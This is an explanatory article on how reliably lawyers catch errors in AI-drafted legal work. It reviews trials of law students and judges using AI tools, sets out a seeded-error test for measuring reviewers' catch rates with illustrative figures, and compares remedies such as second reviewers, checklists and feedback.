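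The last cause, the rarity of errors, matters more as AI improves. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If legal reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 16 of 100 errors in a draft with 1,000 claims, and three of ten errors in a better draft with as many claims. The better draft would have a tenth as many errors before review but almost a fifth as many after it. Better drafts are still safer, but a firm can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors when it buys a better tool.

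Nobody appears to have tested this effect on lawyers reading AI drafts, and it could be smaller for them. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people avoided most misses of rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer. Lawyers can also go back to an earlier page, but busy ones may not.

### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

The best-known trials of lawyering with AI measured the speed and quality of people's work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised one, run in summer 2023. After several hours of training with GPT-4, about 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, some with the tool and some without. The researchers graded the work on a 4.0 scale without knowing who had used AI.

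| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

The students saved time on every task, while their grades hardly changed. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, it helped weaker students more than stronger ones. The students correctly guessed which tasks it had helped with most, which suggests that people can learn where a tool is useful. But people can know that AI is good at contracts without knowing which clause is wrong.

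A grade also depends on both the quality of the AI draft and the student's review. A memo may earn a good mark for structure and analysis and still contain a false citation that the student accepted. Neither the grade nor the time measures how many errors GPT-4 made or how many the students removed.

The next trial came closer to answering this. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of upper-level law students on six tasks. One group used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Another used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it writes, and the third worked without AI. A version of the study appeared in March 2025, and *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (Werner, 2025) reports that 127 students took part.

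Both tools improved the quality of the work, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the students' work, but according to a secondary summary, AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), o1-preview did. Two law firms helped fund the trial, and the makers of both tools gave the students free access but no money.

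Hallucinations in finished work are residual errors. These matter to a client or a court, but their number doesn't show what share of errors reviewers caught. One false statement would remain if Vincent AI had put ten into the drafts and students had removed nine, or if it had put in only one and nobody had noticed. A firm could rely on its reviewers in the first case but not in the second, and the difference would matter as soon as it switched to a less reliable tool.

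In 2026, four Minnesota law professors published a trial of whether using AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that about 100 students took part. They worked on an unfamiliar question about restrictions attached to personal property, in four steps that Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes:

1. Combine five sources into one statement of the rule, in up to 75 minutes. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
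2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Apply the rule to a client's facts, in up to 60 minutes, without AI.
4. Revise that memo in 20 minutes. Both groups used Gemini.

Students who had AI in the first step did 50% to 70% better on it and finished sooner. They also did better in the third step, when nobody had AI. This is encouraging for lawyers who review AI work, because checking it depends on understanding the law. But the result is short-term and comes from a task that takes about an afternoon, and the professors warn that skills may fade over years of use.

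The last step is most like reviewing. Weaker memos often improved, but some stronger ones got worse after the students accepted Gemini's revisions. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, said in an interview that fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to AI may be why (summarised in AI and the Future of Law's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*). The paper advises lawyers not to use AI when they are exhausted or short of time.

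This is sensible advice, but the trial doesn't prove it. All the students had the same 20 minutes, so the trial didn't compare hurried students with unhurried ones. They also all used AI in that step, so the trial doesn't show how the strong students would have revised their memos without AI. Their scores would probably have dropped somewhat even if AI did no harm, because some of the highest first scores came from lucky grading. The researchers would have learned more about review by marking which of Gemini's changes were harmful and counting how many of those the students rejected.

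### Practising lawyers and judges

Experiments on practising lawyers are rare, and none of those described here measured how many AI errors the lawyers caught. Worledge and colleagues mention a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers used an AI model to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure the change in accuracy. AI World describes a field study of 91 legal aid lawyers by Chien and Kim, in which lawyers who got personal support with AI tools reported better outcomes than those who didn't. Self-reports can show that lawyers feel more productive, but they leave out any errors the lawyers didn't notice.

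In by far the largest experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it for a judge's work. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. In a court district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%.

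Appeals fell slightly and the judges' writing scored slightly better, but neither result shows how well the judges checked JudgeGPT. An error affects the appeal rate only if a party notices it and pays for an appeal, and a readable judgment can still be based on a misreading of a statute.

The more useful finding for a law firm is that judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. This kind of training may reduce errors by changing what people ask for, even if it doesn't make them better at spotting mistakes.

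No comparable experiment tests whether partners catch more AI errors than associates. The trials with students show that AI tends to help weaker performers more, and *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4's effect on exam results depended heavily on the student's starting skill. But these results concern the quality of students' finished work, not their ability to catch errors in review. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports a claim that dependence on AI is impairing junior lawyers' judgment. That claim rests on interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial law firms, who are not neutral observers of their juniors and did not test them.

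Experienced people can also be swayed by suggestion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring in judges (being drawn towards a figure they have already seen) and of confirmation bias. A senior lawyer may be no less likely than a junior one to accept a wrong number, despite being more likely to know of a missing case.

### Running a seeded-error test

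A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in documents before review. The test works best on one kind of document at a time.

1. **Choose the drafts.** Take AI drafts from the normal queue, such as 50 research memos. Lock the originals away from the reviewers and plant errors only in copies.
2. **Plant errors of each kind.** One person, the key holder, invents a citation, changes a word in a quotation, alters a page number or a date, and attaches a real case to a point it doesn't support. To seed an omission, the key holder deletes a controlling case that the draft had included. The errors should resemble ones the firm's tools have really made, because crude ones make the reviewers look good.
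3. **Hide them.** Reviewers know that the firm runs tests, but not when, or which documents contain errors. Some memos should have several errors and many should have none.
4. **Record every decision.** For each planted error, note whether the reviewer found it and whether the correction was right. Also note the time spent and everything else the reviewer rejected. A senior lawyer who knows the subject then decides whether each of those other rejections was a real error or a false flag.
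5. **Remove every planted error.** The key holder copies the reviewer's genuine corrections into the locked original, and the firm releases only that version. A second person checks it against the list of planted errors. Nothing goes out until they have ticked off the whole list.
6. **Report the results by type of error,** with the number planted as well as the percentage found.

The firm should not plant errors in a live court filing. If the person with the list of planted errors fell ill on the day of the deadline, an invented case could reach the judge, and the lawyer who signed the filing would have no good excuse. Briefs from closed matters are safer, although reviewers may guess that an old brief is a test and read it more carefully than usual.

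Suppose the firm plants 40 errors in its 50 memos and the reviewers find 30, a catch rate of 75%. With only 40 errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 60% to 86%. The table breaks down these invented results by type.

| Planted error | Found | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68–100% |
| Misquotation or wrong page | 7 of 8 | 88% | 53–98% |
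| Wrong date, amount or name | 7 of 8 | 88% | 53–98% |
| Unsupported citation | 5 of 8 | 63% | 31–86% |
| Omission | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14–69% |

The overall 75% catch rate depends partly on the mix of planted errors. If the key holder had planted 20 fabricated citations and only a few omissions, the same reviewers would have scored much better. The firm should use the catch rate for each type of error, weighted by how often its tools make that type.

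Eight errors of one type are too few to prove much. The interval for omissions overlaps the one for dates and amounts, so even the large gap between them could be partly due to chance. If the firm repeats the test every quarter and its reviewers find 120 of 160 errors over a year, the overall interval narrows to about 68–81%, and the sample for each type grows to 32 errors. Rankings of individual reviewers would be even less reliable. If one reviewer finds six of ten errors and another finds nine of ten, the gap means little, because two reviewers who each catch 75% on average would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

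The test should separately count false flags, which are correct claims that reviewers reject. With 40 claims in each memo, the test covers 2,000 claims, of which about 1,950 are correct. If reviewers reject 59 of those, the false flag rate is 3%, and rechecking them at 15 minutes each takes about 15 hours.

The planted errors also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the reviewers find 12 errors that nobody planted. If they catch real errors at the same 75% rate, there were about 16, and four are still in the memos. With catch rates from 60% to 86%, the range of the interval, between two and eight would remain. These estimates are too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, which seems likely because the key holder can only plant errors that somebody has thought of.

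Putting the 40 errors into ten memos instead of 50 would be cheaper, but it would raise the rate of planted errors from one in every 50 claims to one in every ten. The research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share of errors than they do in ordinary work. A firm that runs the test this way should treat the result as an upper limit on the share its reviewers ordinarily catch.

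### Why a second reviewer may miss the same errors

Two reviewers who each catch 75% of errors would together catch about 94% (1 − 0.25²) if their misses were independent. Their misses are unlikely to be independent if both read the same AI draft, because both see the same confident wording, explanation and highlighted passage, and neither sees a case that the draft omits.

Suppose every reviewer finds the easy half of the errors and has a 50% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer then catches 75% of the errors on average, but two together catch only 87.5%. If instead a quarter of the errors come with explanations plausible enough to convince every reviewer, and every reviewer finds the rest, two reviewers catch 75%, the same as one.

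The value of a second review depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. In the earlier memo with two errors, the first reviewer misses 0.5 on average. If the reviewers miss errors independently, a second full reread of six hours catches another 0.375, so it is worth doing when catching an error is worth more than 16 hours of work. In the case with easy and hard errors, the reread catches 0.25, and the threshold rises to 24 hours. If the second reviewer misses every error the first missed, the reread is never worth doing.

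In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. The crews worked together, whereas two lawyers can review separately, so the result may underestimate how much a second reviewer would help a law firm.

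The second lawyer's review will be more independent if they start from the sources. For a research memo, they could first receive only the client's question, spend 30 minutes listing the authorities they would expect, and then compare that list with the draft. This is one of the few checks aimed at omissions, and it takes far less time than another full reread. Giving the second lawyer the first reviewer's marked-up copy makes their review less independent, because they will tend to look where the first reviewer looked.

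### Comparing the remedies

None of the usual remedies has a good trial on lawyers checking AI work. The ratings of cost below are estimates.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Both groups in the Default Assistant trial had one, so its effect is unknown | Low | Documents with fixed contents |
| Second reviewer | Crews did no better than individuals in a simulated cockpit | High | High-stakes work, if the second person starts from the sources |
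| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Reduced over-reliance in an experiment with the public | Medium | Short factual questions |
| Rotation and breaks | Indirect: testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a coding session | Low to medium | Long runs of similar items |
| Limits on time | Indirect. A tight limit may reduce checking | Low | Capping the length of a session, not the time for each item |
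| Feedback on missed errors | Helped people find rare targets in images | Medium, because it needs known errors | Any work that the firm already tests |

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer has the most direct support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to make it healthier, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some designs made people think before they saw the advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system only added an explanation. They also disliked the most helpful designs the most, so a firm should expect complaints.

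Asking reviewers to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's would save no time on a whole brief, because they would have to write the brief themselves. For a single fact, such as a notice period, it takes little time. The software can show the linked clause and hide the AI's answer until the reviewer types in their own. The reviewer still doesn't have to search for the page, but can't simply agree with the AI's number. However, the AI chose the clause, so the reviewer won't see an amendment that the AI overlooked.

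Feedback is the most natural addition to seeded errors. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people looking carefully when targets became rare again. A law firm could copy this by starting a long contract review with ten minutes of heavily seeded material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which is a reason to show new users the system's errors early.

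In a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. This is at most weak further support. The cause could run the other way, since students who check more will find more fabrications, and the survey didn't test whether the students caught any errors.

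Checklists and rotation take little enough effort to try without much evidence. A checklist should require the reviewer to record something found only in the source, such as the page on which the court states the rule, because a reviewer can easily tick a box marked "citations checked" without opening anything. Rotation is riskier in a large matter, because a lawyer who joins in the third week doesn't know the file and may miss a factual error that the previous reviewer would have noticed.

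A firm can test any of these remedies by applying it to a random half of its seeded documents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 75% to 85%, it would have to plant about 250 errors in each half. Detecting a rise from 75% to 95% would take about 50 in each half. Most firms can therefore detect only a large improvement by themselves. To detect smaller improvements, they would have to pool their results with other firms that use the same tool on the same kind of work.
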